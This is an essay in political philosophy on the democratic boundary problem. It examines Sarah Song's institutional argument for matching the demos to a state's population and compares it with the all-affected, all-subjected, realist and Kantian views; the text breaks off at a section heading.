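# The institutional argument that a democratic people must be bounded by a state

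## Who the people are, and why the state is one answer

Democracy is rule by the people. Political theorists use the Greek word *demos* for the people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions, and every democracy needs a demos before it can decide anything. The question of how to choose one is called the boundary problem, a name that comes from a 1983 article by the political theorist Frederick Whelan. One answer is that the demos should match the population of a territorial state. The institutional argument supports this answer on the grounds that state institutions enforce collective decisions, protect equal rights, sustain trust and give representatives a known public to answer to. The political theorist Sarah Song defends a version of this argument in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (2012).

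The problem has practical consequences. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius discusses the Good Friday Agreement, the treaty meant to settle the conflict in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum on it, while the citizens of Great Britain had no vote and were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats who wanted a referendum and still disagree about who should vote in it.

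### The regress

A preliminary vote on which electorate should decide would only move that disagreement back a step. The preliminary vote needs an electorate too, and the Unionist and the nationalist will disagree about that one for the same reasons. A vote on the preliminary electorate would raise the same problem. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, says the sequence continues *ad infinitum*, since each question of membership raises another, higher-order one. David Miller (2020) writes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a democracy with limited membership apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down".

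Because of the regress, a vote cannot determine the original membership. Something else has to, whether conquest, inheritance, a treaty or a principle that someone applies. Some memberships may still be better than others, depending on whether democrats have any grounds for criticising a demos that already exists.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, thought that democracy itself gives no grounds for objecting to whom a community excludes from the vote. He regarded democracy as a political method for arriving at decisions. Every country denies the vote to people below some age because it considers them unfit to use it. But fitness is a matter of opinion and of degree, so some set of rules has to establish who has it. In his view, a community that excludes religious dissenters or women because it sincerely believes them unfit is doing the same kind of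 thing as one that excludes children. He suggested that we must leave it "to every populus to define himself". Outsiders may reject a community's beliefs about religion or sex, but Schumpeter advised them to attack those beliefs rather than call the exclusion undemocratic.

In a footnote to the passage, he gives examples of what a race-conscious nation may do. Black people in the southern United States were often deprived of the vote, and Germany excluded Jews from citizenship.

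The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that this leads to absurdities. Southern states excluded Black Americans from the demos, and Dahl argued, in a passage that Song quotes, that the South was to that extent undemocratic in relation to its Black population. On Schumpeter's account, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Schumpeter went further, holding that the rule of the Bolshevik party would not in itself make the Soviet Republic undemocratic. In his view, it was undemocratic only because the party ran its own affairs undemocratically.

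A determined follower of Schumpeter could accept all of these results, but Schumpeter's own wording raises a harder problem. His test is whether "the society in question admits" the reasons for an exclusion. White Southerners admitted them. Their agreement counts as Southern society's acceptance only if Black Southerners are already excluded from that society, so the test relies on the boundary it was supposed to explain. The comparison with children is also weak, because children grow up and get the vote, while a racial bar lasts for life.

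### Whether democratic theory can answer at all

Whelan's position was more careful and more pessimistic than Schumpeter's. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot settle who is in the group, a question that logically comes first. He concluded that the boundary problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory", and hoped that admitting this would moderate the larger claims people make for democracy.

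Song accepts that the circle is vicious if democracy is only a procedure, but she argues that it is also a set of values. She thinks people should want democratic decisions because they are equals, with no person intrinsically superior to another. That value can help us judge who should decide as well as how they should decide. Arrhenius reaches a similar conclusion by separating democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal. We shouldn't expect a decision method to determine who uses it. That depends on the ideal behind our choice of method, together with facts about the world. For instance, a utilitarian who favours elections because they raise welfare should choose the electorate that makes total welfare highest.

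This seems to be enough to defeat the claim that democratic theory has nothing to offer here. But somebody still has to act on the reasons, and people who share the value of equality can disagree about what it implies. The equal moral worth of all human beings is also different from the equal political standing of a demos's members, and Song warns that theorists tend to slide from one to the other. If equality means only that members must have equal power, it does not determine who the members are.

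Dahl criticised Schumpeter in the name of democratic values, yet he also thought that one cannot determine the proper unit of democracy from within democratic theory. The two positions are compatible. Black Southerners lived in the United States under its laws, so their claim to vote there did not depend on redrawing a border. Whether the right unit is Northern Ireland, the whole island of Ireland or the United Kingdom is a different question. Miller uses *constituency* for the people entitled to take part, *domain* for the places and people to which decisions apply, and *scope* for the range of issues on which a body may decide. Once the domain is settled, equality fairly clearly determines the constituency. It is much less clear how equality could settle the domain, and the case for the state is largely about domain.

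### Two principles of inclusion

Most recent writers have looked for a general rule of inclusion. The **all-affected principle** holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius illustrates the principle's appeal with Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the south coast of Sweden that is within forty kilometres of all of Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, and the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

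The **all-subjected principle** holds that everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. Song calls the version concerned with state coercion the coercion principle. A foreigner who has settled permanently in a country must obey its laws under threat of the same penalties as the neighbours, but often has no vote there. Under this principle, that is a democratic defect. The principle rests on personal autonomy: coercion subjects one person to the will of another, so rules may be imposed on people only if they have a share in making them. This argument would not give Danes living near Barsebäck a say, because a Swedish power station can endanger them without the Swedish state giving them any orders.

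Both principles tend towards a demos that includes nearly everyone in the world, and the all-affected principle does so strongly. Trade, pollution and war cross borders. The political philosopher Robert Goodin also identifies a circularity in the principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides, and that was the original question. To avoid this, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible vote might affect, which is virtually everybody. Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes does not shrink this group very much. Song points out that some American trade decisions affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many US citizens, so the Latin Americans would get the greater say.

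One response is to deny that being affected by a decision entitles anyone to a vote on it. Miller observes that job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration of their interests, which is a weaker claim than a right to take part.

The all-subjected principle looks narrower, and whether it also extends the demos beyond the state is disputed. Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, with weapons and detention if necessary. He concludes that the state owes those foreigners a democratic justification of its border regime, and that the demos is "in principle unbounded". Arrhenius reaches much the same result by considering legal liability. Swedish seat belt law binds him even if he never gets into a car, because he would be liable if he rode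 in one without a belt. By that reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable too.

Miller responds that subjection gives a person a claim to inclusion when it actually shapes their life, by protecting some options and closing off others, so hypothetical liability is irrelevant. This answers the seat belt example, but it is less convincing at the border, where a refusal of entry can shape a life as much as most domestic laws do.

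### State, nation, territory and citizenship

The state-bounded view would stop this expansion at the edge of a state. People use "state", "country" and "nation" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, so it helps to distinguish them. Song follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining the **state** as an association that enforces its own order and holds a monopoly on legitimate violence for that purpose. This definition concerns power and its acceptance, not culture or descent. International law defines a state differently. Under the Montevideo Convention, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

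A **territory** is an area of land over which some authority has jurisdiction. A **nation** is a group whose members see themselves as one people, usually because of a common history or culture. It may have no state of its own, or share one with other nations. **Citizenship** is legal membership of a state, which a person can keep while living elsewhere. "The people of France" might therefore mean everyone who lives in France, everyone who holds French citizenship or everyone who is French by culture, and each definition would produce a different electorate.

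Actual voting rules follow none of these lines exactly. In Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Goodin lists the mismatches. Children, foreign visitors and permanent residents without citizenship are inside the border but generally cannot vote in national elections, while many citizens abroad can. He regards these as exceptions to a mostly territorial arrangement. Song's view leaves room for giving resident noncitizens the vote, provided this is consistent with political equality for existing citizens.

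### The institutional and the nationalist argument

Nationalists can also end up defending a demos with the borders of a state, but for different reasons. They hold that a nation exists before politics and is the proper demos, and that a state matters because it lets the nation govern itself or protects its way of life. Song associates this position with Michael Walzer and with Miller's earlier work. It faces its own version of the regress. According to *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), cultural nationalism and democratic theory both justify power by appealing to the very people subject to it. A nationalist still has to explain who belongs to the nation, and people fight over that at least as bitterly as they do over the franchise.

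The institutional argument does not require the people to be a nation already. It relies on the claim that modern states are the main instruments for securing the rights on which democracy depends, which Song calls a "historically contingent but morally relevant fact". A state containing several nations can therefore be a suitable boundary for a demos if its institutions work. The argument depends on evidence about courts and legislatures rather than evidence about ancestry. Like the nationalist argument, it appeals to solidarity, the concern that people have for one another's interests. Song thinks democracy needs solidarity, but she does not make a common nationality its sole or primary basis. In his 2020 article, Miller also argues from political equality and solidarity, and finds that they often favour existing states and sometimes favour moving a boundary.

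Arrhenius objects that defining the people by a state's territory gives no guidance where borders are disputed and ignores whom a decision harms. He imagines the US government holding a referendum on whether to conduct nuclear tests in Nevada or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. American voters choose the border, and under the territorial rule there is nothing wrong with leaving Mexicans out of the vote. Song concedes that there may be good arguments for altering existing borders, and she wants states to limit the harm they do to outsiders through treaties and partial representation. But the claim that a demos needs a state does not settle which state it should be. Northern Ireland, for example, would belong to a functioning state under either the Unionist's plan or the nationalist's.

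Anyone who built an AI system to serve a population's idealized values would face a similar question. Those values are roughly what the population's members would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The builders would need a rule for who belongs to the population before the system could work out what it values, and the reasons for drawing the boundary at the state may or may not apply to such a system.

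## The argument from the conditions of democracy to the state

Song's case for the state mixes claims about what democracy means with claims about how institutions work. A critic can accept some of these and reject others, so it is worth setting the argument out in steps. As Song presents it in her 2012 article, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Democracy has substantive conditions as well as procedures, because the reason for deciding things democratically is that people are one another's equals. (Conceptual, resting on a moral claim.)
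2. Political equality is part of what democracy is. It consists of equal rights and liberties together with equal opportunities to influence decisions. (Conceptual, though moral argument has to settle which rights these are.)
3. Solidarity is a means to political equality. (Empirical.)
4. Political equality and solidarity both need a demos that has a boundary and stays much the same from one decision to the next. (Empirical.)
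5. The modern state secures these conditions, and its borders mark out a demos of this kind. (Empirical.)
6. So there is a prima facie case, which other reasons might outweigh, for matching the demos to the population of the state. (Moral.)

Song calls political equality a constitutive condition of democracy, meaning that it is part of what democracy is, and solidarity an instrumental one, meaning that it is a means to democracy. Democracy could therefore do without solidarity if rich citizens supported redistribution and opponents listened to each other for some other reason. Some theorists include solidarity in the definition of democracy, or hold that democracy cannot begin without it. Song defends only the more modest instrumental claim, which evidence could overturn.

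How much the argument requires of a state depends on the conception of democracy used in its second step. Dahl treats voting as a way of adding up people's preferences, and his list of essential rights is political: the vote, political speech, assembly and a free press. Song prefers a deliberative conception, on which citizens give one another reasons and may change their minds, so she adds religious freedom and nonpolitical speech. Someone who holds Dahl's shorter list can accept the form of the argument, but securing the rights on that list will take less solidarity, and perhaps a less capable state.

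The argument also leaves out a premise, because facts about how institutions work cannot by themselves establish how anyone ought to draw a boundary. The equality in the first step supplies some moral content, but Song also needs a rule for applying it, something like "draw the boundaries of a demos where people can best meet the conditions of democracy". She relies on this rule throughout without listing it as a step, and it is open to challenge. A Mexican farmer whose livelihood depends on American trade policy could accept every empirical premise, agree that giving her a vote would make American democracy work a little worse, and still think it unfair that she has no vote. Song answers that such a person deserves a remedy, but one that does not change the electorate.

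Song describes the state's role as "historically contingent but morally relevant". It is contingent because modern states are not part of the idea of democracy, and some other institution may one day protect rights as well as they do. It is morally relevant because people who care about political equality have reason to care about whatever actually secures it. Similarly, if a passenger collapses on a train, a doctor who happens to be aboard ought to help because she can, even though she is there by chance.

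This also means that Song has no reason to defend a state that has stopped protecting its people's rights, or to prefer states to a future institution that protected them better. She does not claim that present states do this well. She writes that the prospects for political equality inside a state "may be dim", but that they are "even dimmer" in a global or constantly changing demos. To refute her, a critic has to show that a different kind of demos would do better, not just that existing states are unequal.

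### From a state to this state

If all the premises are true, they show that democracy needs a state, but not that it needs more than one. A world state would also have courts, police and a settled membership, so Song has to argue separately that it would threaten freedom and cultural variety and leave each voter with very little voice. Even if there should be many states, the premises don't settle which one a particular population should belong to, as in the case of Northern Ireland.

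Czechs and Slovaks shared a state until the end of 1992 and have had separate ones since. Under both arrangements, they had courts, elections and politicians who knew which public they answered to. Song's premises fit a Czechoslovak demos and also separate Czech and Slovak ones, so a Slovak in 1992 could not have used them to decide whether to support independence.

Song says she does not favour the status quo for its own sake, and she mentions possible reasons for altering a border, including rectifying a historical injustice and helping a minority that always loses. Her argument supports an existing border only if the state inside it meets the conditions of democracy better than the available alternatives would, which has to be checked case by case.

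The argument also leaves a gap between the state's territory and its electorate. A state can protect rights, sustain trust and give representatives a known public even if that public is only part of the population. Switzerland had settled borders and working courts long before 1971, when women gained the vote in federal elections. The objection to excluding them is that women were men's equals and lived under the same laws, which applies the all-subjected principle within a territory.

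Song is willing to use the principle in this way. She thinks both principles of inclusion may serve as "supplementary principles for adjusting the boundaries of the demos", and she uses them to support votes for resident noncitizens where this is consistent with equality among existing citizens. There seem to be few cases where it would not be, because a new voter dilutes everyone else's vote by the same amount and so leaves existing citizens equal to one another. A large number of short-term residents might strain solidarity, but that would justify at most a waiting period.

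### Changing the border or the agenda instead of the electorate

Miller thinks it is a mistake to look for a single rule about who should vote, because a democratic body has a domain (where its decisions apply) and a scope (the matters it decides) as well as a constituency (the people who decide). Ideally the three match, so that a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs, and the decisions apply where they, and only they, live. When the three don't match, one could add voters, but one could also change the domain or the scope.

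Oxford City Council decides on rubbish collection in the city but not on health services, and it isn't obvious that this is undemocratic. Fishermen's interest in fishing quotas may entitle them to a voice, but it doesn't settle whether a local, national or regional body should set the quotas. These are questions of scope, but in other cases the domain is at fault. Some states make terrorism or drug trafficking a crime wherever in the world it happens, and Goodin argues that this makes people everywhere subject to those states' laws and so gives them a claim to a vote. Miller would prefer states to stop making such far-reaching laws, except where self-defence requires them, and to rely on reciprocal arrangements with other governments. Domains can also change when a region secedes, or when two countries with closely linked interests merge.

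The same approach works for the power station at Barsebäck. Giving Danes a vote in Swedish elections would have changed the constituency. Sweden and Denmark could instead have given a joint body control over nuclear plants near their shared coast, which would have narrowed the scope of what the Swedish parliament decided alone. In Arrhenius's imaginary referendum on nuclear tests, a treaty could remove the Mexican border from the list of possible sites, so that no electorate could choose it.

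That might protect Mexicans better than votes would. Miller points out that adding a group to the electorate helps the group only if it changes the outcome. Americans outnumber Mexicans by more than two to one, so Mexicans would lose a joint referendum if Americans voted as a bloc. Miller adds that including a minority can backfire if the majority hardens its position in response.

Unlike Song's premises, Miller's approach also provides a test for particular borders. He argues that when political equality supports keeping existing states, it does so only because they now contain "populations capable of living together as political equals". If one group uses its majority to settle every cultural question in its own favour, without concessions, that reason no longer applies and equality supports redrawing the border.

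But the regress returns when people have to choose between remedies. A minority may want to secede while the majority offers it more autonomy, and Miller doesn't say whose preference should prevail. A new border can also leave a new minority in a state it doesn't want to belong to.

For outsiders, Song proposes treaties in which states agree to limit the harm they do abroad, which would narrow what each electorate may decide. Her other proposals give foreigners some access to the decision. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter suggested that pairs of countries exchange seats in their legislatures, so that British parliamentarians might sit and vote on certain issues in the French National Assembly, and French ones in the British Parliament. Under an earlier proposal by Miller, a country's representatives could speak, but not vote, in a foreign legislature whose decisions coerce or affect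 their people. Song also suggests forums of randomly selected citizens, for instance from the United States and Mexico, who would deliberate about migration and trade and recommend policies.

She admits that all of this falls short of full participation and that powerful states might treat foreign representatives as tokens. She thinks a representative with a voice but no vote may have some influence when the majority is uninformed or undecided. But the farmer in Mexico has most to fear from an American majority that knows what it wants, and speaking rights will do little to protect her from it. A binding treaty would do more, if her government had the bargaining power to get one.

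### Existing borders and people without a state

One could object that Song's kind of evidence favours existing borders, even though she does not defend them as such. Trust and working courts take a long time to develop, and they develop inside the borders that already exist, so a region that has never governed itself has no record of sustaining them as a state.

This bias is sensible up to a point, since a working court protects people better than a plan for one. Some philosophers go further and say that, because all borders are arbitrary, changing them only replaces one arbitrary line with another. Miller replies that people have redrawn borders in ways that were good for democracy, typically where the old borders enclosed populations that found it difficult to live together as one people. Regions inside a federation are also better understood than the objection suggests, since many already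 have their own parliaments and courts.

The exclusion of stateless people, whom no state considers its nationals, is harder to defend. *Is world citizenship the solution to statelessness?* (Staples, 2026) cites a United Nations figure of at least 4.4 million and notes that nobody knows the true number. If each state's demos consists of its citizens, stateless people belong to no demos. Song's reasoning also implies that they are in particular danger, because rights need an enforcer and no state accepts these people as its own.

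A defender of the institutional argument can reply that stateless people nearly always live in some state's territory, under its police and courts. A demos made up of the state's whole adult population would include them, and Song's support for resident noncitizens suggests the same conclusion. This reply does little for someone whom one state has expelled and no other will admit. The argument implies that she should have a state, but it doesn't specify which state must take her.

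People whose government has collapsed may have a nationality but no working institutions to back it. The argument gives them a good reason to build a state, but it does not help them decide who should take part in designing one, because it identifies a people by its institutions and theirs do not exist yet.

### A people that justifies the power that defines it

Abizadeh raises a more general version of this difficulty in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012). He calls democratic theory and cultural nationalism "self-referential" because both appeal to the people subject to power. Both must therefore answer together the questions of what makes power legitimate and who the people are. He thinks they cannot do this as long as they assume that a people with definite boundaries existed before politics and can be the foundation of political power.

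Nationalists cannot find the people's boundaries in culture, because political power shapes culture, for instance through schools. They are then tempted to look for something politics has not shaped, such as descent, which turns cultural nationalism into ethnic nationalism. Democrats who try to derive the boundaries from the will of the people face the regress, and if they fill the gap with the nationalist's culture, their position also turns into ethnic nationalism. Abizadeh instead starts from existing political power and asks how to justify it to everyone subject to it, including, in his view, the people a civic boundary excludes.

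This objection applies only partly to Song, because she bases the boundary on how well institutions serve political equality, not on a prior nation or the people's will. Outsiders can examine how well institutions serve political equality as easily as members can.

But this equality is equality among members. A state that expelled a minority and then governed everyone left as equals would have a stable demos, and quite possibly a trusting one. Song can condemn the expulsion because the state violated the rights of its own members. She has more difficulty explaining why someone who was never a member should accept the border, when the rights that support it belong to other people.

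She could reply that the system of states as a whole secures everyone's rights, because each person has a state somewhere. That justification would at least address outsiders as well as insiders. But the system doesn't secure the rights of stateless people, or of people whose own governments persecute them.

Abizadeh holds that the demos is unbounded, but as Song reports, he thinks that border controls could become legitimate if cosmopolitan democratic institutions existed in which both citizens and foreigners received actual justifications for them. The political theorist Shmuel Nili doubts that the boundary problem can support a demand for global institutions at all. In *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017), he calls the problem "an analytical distraction" in thinking about such reforms. Some reasons for international institutions, such as preventing war, do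 not depend on who belongs to the demos.

### A decision by tomorrow morning

In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Jan Rodin (2025) answers Abizadeh from the tradition of political realism, which takes its standards from the practice of politics rather than from a prior moral theory. Rodin follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. On this view, a legitimate state must also justify its power to its subjects in terms that make sense to them, given when and where they live. Rodin accepts Williams's view that only liberal states can do this in modern societies.

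Rodin then asks how anyone could make a democratic decision tomorrow morning if they first had to spend the evening deliberating about who ought to make it. His test for a rule of membership is whether people can act on it straight away, without reopening the question of who takes part. He argues that the register of adult citizens passes this test and that the all-subjected principle fails it, because the principle never yields a definite list of people. Under his alternative, the "all-attested principle", the demos consists of those who hold the right to vote when a decision comes up, and only they may decide whether to admit others. He compares this to the view of the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues for a strong presumption that democratic states should keep the boundaries they have. Foreigners may have claims of justice against a state, but Rodin thinks these do not affect its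 legitimacy.

Rodin arrives at nearly the same demos as Song but relies much less on political equality, and as a result any definite register of voters would pass his test. The whites-only register of apartheid South Africa would pass, since white voters could go to the polls without first debating who was a member. Rodin doesn't want this result, and he calls Schumpeter's purely descriptive account of the demos "normatively bankrupt". His safeguard is that a state must enfranchise a group once its inclusion begins to make sense to the existing citizens. The excluded group has no part in that judgement, just as Black Southerners had no part in Schumpeter's test of what Southern society admitted. Rodin could answer that racial exclusion no longer makes sense to the citizens of liberal states. This gives some protection, but only as long as those citizens keep that opinion.

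Williams's definition of a subject is also wider than Rodin needs. It covers anyone in the state's power "whom by its own lights it can rightfully coerce under its laws", which plainly includes foreigners who live in the country. Rodin has to equate subjects with citizens, and he acknowledges that this premise is contested. His test doesn't support the premise, because officials could quickly compile a register of adult residents that was just as definite. The need to get on with decisions is a good reason to have a fixed register, but not to exclude foreign residents from it.

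### Whether there is a general rule at all

Song, Abizadeh and Rodin all look for a general answer to who belongs to the demos. The political philosopher Laura Valentini doubts that one exists. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) uses "democracy" for a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free and fair elections and broadly majoritarian voting. She argues that these institutions are justified by how, in particular circumstances, they serve or express other values, including equality, peace, security and respect for basic rights. In a deeply divided society where people do not trust each other, introducing elections can damage the values that justify them elsewhere.

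She begins with everyday decisions to show that no single principle of inclusion fits them all. Marc should choose which charity gets his money, because the money is his and donations are meant to be voluntary. A lecturer should set the exam for her own course, because exams tend to be fairer that way. A university department might appoint a new colleague by a vote of all its members or through a small committee with outside experts, and which is better depends on the department. If someone tries to force his way into a flat, the police may keep him out, and he has no right to a say even though they are coercing him.

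The examples are very different from a national legislature, however, and the failure of the principles she examines doesn't prove that there is no better one. Her political case is more relevant. Valentini is an Italian citizen who was living in Britain in 2016. She had no vote in that year's referendum on leaving the European Union, and none in the American presidential election a few months later. She thinks the American result mattered more to her, since she could move away from Brexit (and did) but could not escape the effects of a Trump presidency. Yet being excluded from the referendum troubled her considerably more. She did not resent having no vote in British general elections either, so living in Britain cannot by itself explain the difference.

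Valentini offers two explanations. First, letting long-term EU residents vote in the referendum would have been feasible, while giving a vote to everyone affected by an American election would be unworkable. Second, EU citizens had settled in Britain on the understanding that its membership guaranteed their rights, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without their agreement. She concedes that the second point is disputable, because every member state's right to leave was arguably among the terms from the start.

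If Valentini is right, a resident can have a claim to vote on one question and not on another, which counts against giving each state a single demos for every purpose. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of her own sense of grievance, which she says others in her position shared. Song could also reply that a wider electorate for one exceptional constitutional question would hardly threaten the stability that political equality needs.

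Song and Valentini disagree less than they seem to, since both reach their conclusions about institutions by combining values with contingent facts. They differ over whether political equality has a special place among those values. Song considers it part of democracy itself, so a system that gives up some equality for the sake of security is less democratic. Valentini sees only a rhetorical advantage in calling one value "democratic", and would weigh equality alongside the rest. On her approach, a state-bounded demos is a good arrangement wherever states serve these values best, which can be judged by how well they enforce decisions, protect rights and keep people's trust.

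## Enforcing decisions and protecting equal rights

Song's first reason for matching the demos to a state is that equal political rights depend on states to make rules, judge disputes and enforce decisions. Suppose an official removes a woman's name from the electoral register because he believes she has moved away, and she says she hasn't. Protecting her right to vote requires a rule about where people vote, a judgment about whether she has moved, and a way to make the official restore her name if he refuses. In a modern state, a legislature makes the rule, a court judges the dispute, and officials backed by police compel compliance.

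Different bodies can make laws, judge disputes and enforce judgments. Medieval Iceland had a lawmaking assembly and courts but no executive, so anyone who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself with whatever allies he could gather. The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states but has no police to enforce its judgments. Even if people need a common judge, it does not follow that they need a common police force, and neither need establishes who should vote.

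### Assurance

The classic argument for a power that compels compliance comes from Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). If two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, one this week and the other the next, the farmer who works first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because by then his neighbour's grain is already in the barn. Hobbes thinks promises are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice unless people fear a power that can punish them. Such a power makes it safe for either farmer to go first, whereas in its absence any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void.

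Hobbes doesn't assume that everyone is wicked. He holds that it is rational to seek peace, keep agreements and acknowledge others as equals. But someone who did this where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", so Hobbes thinks people are obliged to follow these rules only when they have enough security that others will too. He considers people to be at war whenever they have no assurance of peace, even if nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower.

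The assurance therefore has to last. Hobbes says that people who unite under one command for a single battle or war split up once it ends, because their interests differ again. A demos assembled for a single decision would face a similar problem if its enforcer disbanded with it. Hobbes sets no fixed size for the lasting group, but it has to be large enough to be safe from the enemies it fears. Many different borders could meet that requirement.

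### Four people and a common pot

A small example shows what enforcement adds. Four people have 10 tokens each, which they can keep or put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes everything, the 40 tokens become 64 and each person gets 16, compared with the 10 each would have if nobody contributed.

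A contributor gets back only 0.4 of a token for each token she puts in, because the other three share the rest. If she contributes 10 tokens, she gets back 4 and loses 6, whatever the others do. Four people who care only about their own tokens will therefore keep them all and end up with 10 each, although they would all prefer 16.

An expected fine above 6 tokens makes contributing the better choice. If the enforcer catches half of those who keep their tokens, for instance, a fine of 13 costs them 6.5 on average. When everyone complies, nobody pays the fine and the group gains 24 tokens in total, so it benefits from having the enforcer as long as the enforcer costs less than that to run.

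Unlike these four, who would keep their tokens even if they were certain the others would contribute, Hobbes's well-disposed person would gladly contribute if he could rely on the others. He holds back only because he fears being the only one to contribute. The fine reassures him mainly because it applies to everyone else. How much force a state needs depends partly on how many people are like him.

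Suppose that the enforcer can reach only three of the four. Those three contribute, their 30 tokens become 48, and everyone gets 12 from the pot. The fourth person has kept his 10, so he ends up with 22. The three are still better off than they would be without enforcement, but each has 4 tokens fewer than under full compliance. If the enforcer could reach only two people, they would get 8 each, less than the 10 they would have had without enforcement.

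This is a good reason to match the enforcer's reach to the group that shares the benefits, but not always a reason to extend that reach. If the benefit is something like a toll road, the three can exclude the fourth person and divide their 48 tokens among themselves. Each then gets 16, the same as if all four had contributed. They cannot exclude him from clean air or defence against invasion, so for those they need his compliance, either under their own enforcer or through an agreement with whoever has power over him.

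The example leaves open who should vote. A fine would secure the same contributions if a king, a company or an AI system imposed it. Suppose the enforcer has power over all four people but only three have votes. Those three could order everyone to contribute and then divide the 64 tokens among themselves, getting just over 21 each and leaving the fourth person with nothing. He would be better off with no enforcer. Giving him a vote would not help much, because the other three could outvote him. We need a claim about what people owe one another as equals to explain why this is wrong. The all-subjected principle would give him a vote because the enforcer coerces him, but he would also need rights that the other three could not vote away.

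### Disagreement among honest people

The four people at least agree about the rules. In the *Science of Right*, Immanuel Kant (1797) argues that people would need a state even if they all meant well, because in a state of nature, without public law, each person does "what seems good and right in his own eyes".

One of Kant's examples is a man who buys a horse at a public market and later learns it was stolen. The buyer can say that he took nothing from anyone and could not have traced the horse's ownership back without end, while the owner can say that a thief had no right to sell it. They can disagree without either being dishonest or greedy. Kant thinks that the owner has the better claim by private reasoning, but that a court should let the buyer keep the horse if he followed the market's legal rules, leaving the owner to make his claim against the seller. A court needs a rule it can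 apply with certainty, and it can check whether a sale followed the market's rules more easily than it can discover who first owned the horse.

If the owner took the horse back by force, or the buyer kept it by force, he would be imposing his view of their rights on an equal with as much authority as he has. Kant concludes that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another have a duty to enter a condition in which public law settles what belongs to whom and a power separate from all of them secures it. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, emphasises that this gives public bodies powers that private persons lack. A judge is therefore doing something different from a strong neighbour who reaches the same verdict.

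Hobbes and Kant agree more than this suggests. Hobbes also says that no one is a fit arbitrator in his own cause, and Kant also thinks that people need not respect others' possessions without a guarantee that others will respect theirs. But Hobbes mostly appeals to each person's wish to survive, while Kant appeals to what equals may do to one another, which is closer to Song's concern. *The Postulate of Public Right* stresses that Kant offers his claim as a postulate of practical reason. Song's claim about modern states is contingent, so she needs evidence that they enforce decisions and protect equal rights better than any alternative would.

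The buyer and owner could use a private arbitrator if both agreed on one and accepted the verdict. If the owner refuses, or each of them hires a different arbitrator, somebody still has to determine whose decision counts. But the argument does not show that this authority must be as large as a state of eighty million people, since a village court could settle the ownership of a horse.

The argument becomes more ambitious once we ask which people cannot avoid dealing with one another. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron's proximity principle, which he takes from Kant, is that people should share a state with those who live near them. In Bowman's collection, Goodin replies that nearness mattered only because people interacted more often and more deeply with their neighbours, and that many now interact this way with people far away. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues, by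 contrast, that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another so much that justice between them requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. This is a disagreement about degree, and the argument from disagreement contains no measure of how much interaction is enough.

Kant's account is also a poor guide to who should vote. He holds that only the united will of the whole people may make law, since people cannot wrong themselves by decisions that all of them make about all of them. He then denies the vote to servants, apprentices and all women because they depend on others for their living. He calls them "passive" citizens, whom the law must protect and who must be able to work their way up to active citizenship, though he doesn't explain how a woman could do so. Excluding women seems to me inconsistent with his reason for giving the people the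 power to legislate, because that reason gives women no assurance that laws made without them won't wrong them.

### Two routes between democracy and the state

Song combines both arguments. She says that without a state, people will disagree about what rights they have and when someone has violated them. Even if they agreed, she says, some would not respect those rights without a common enforcer. She argues that states can secure the rights that make up political equality.

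Thomas Christiano uses similar premises in a different order. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he argues that the state is morally necessary because it establishes justice and basic security and provides public goods. His argument for democracy depends on people needing the state for these purposes. People disagree about what justice requires, and their judgements tend to favour interests and experiences like their own. If a few people decided for everyone, the rest would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. An equal say lets each person see that the others are treating her as an equal, even when she loses the vote.

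Song begins with democracy and asks what it needs, while Christiano begins with an institution that people need anyway and asks how they can run it fairly. Song thinks her argument is consistent with his. His argument explains why a state's residents should have votes in it, which the need for an enforcer does not, but it depends on residents having roughly equal stakes in what the state does.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, supports this with the idea of a common world, a group in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. He suggests that states helped create such worlds through their laws, schools and public services, and that in many political societies a common world includes 80 to 90 percent of the population, though this figure is an impression rather than a measurement. Song doubts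 that citizens' stakes are roughly equal, because so many of people's fundamental interests now cross borders. Christiano gives state borders no ultimate moral significance. He regards present states as limited attempts at justice, worth protecting for now, and hopes that regional and eventually global institutions will grow out of them.

### Which rights the enforcer has to protect

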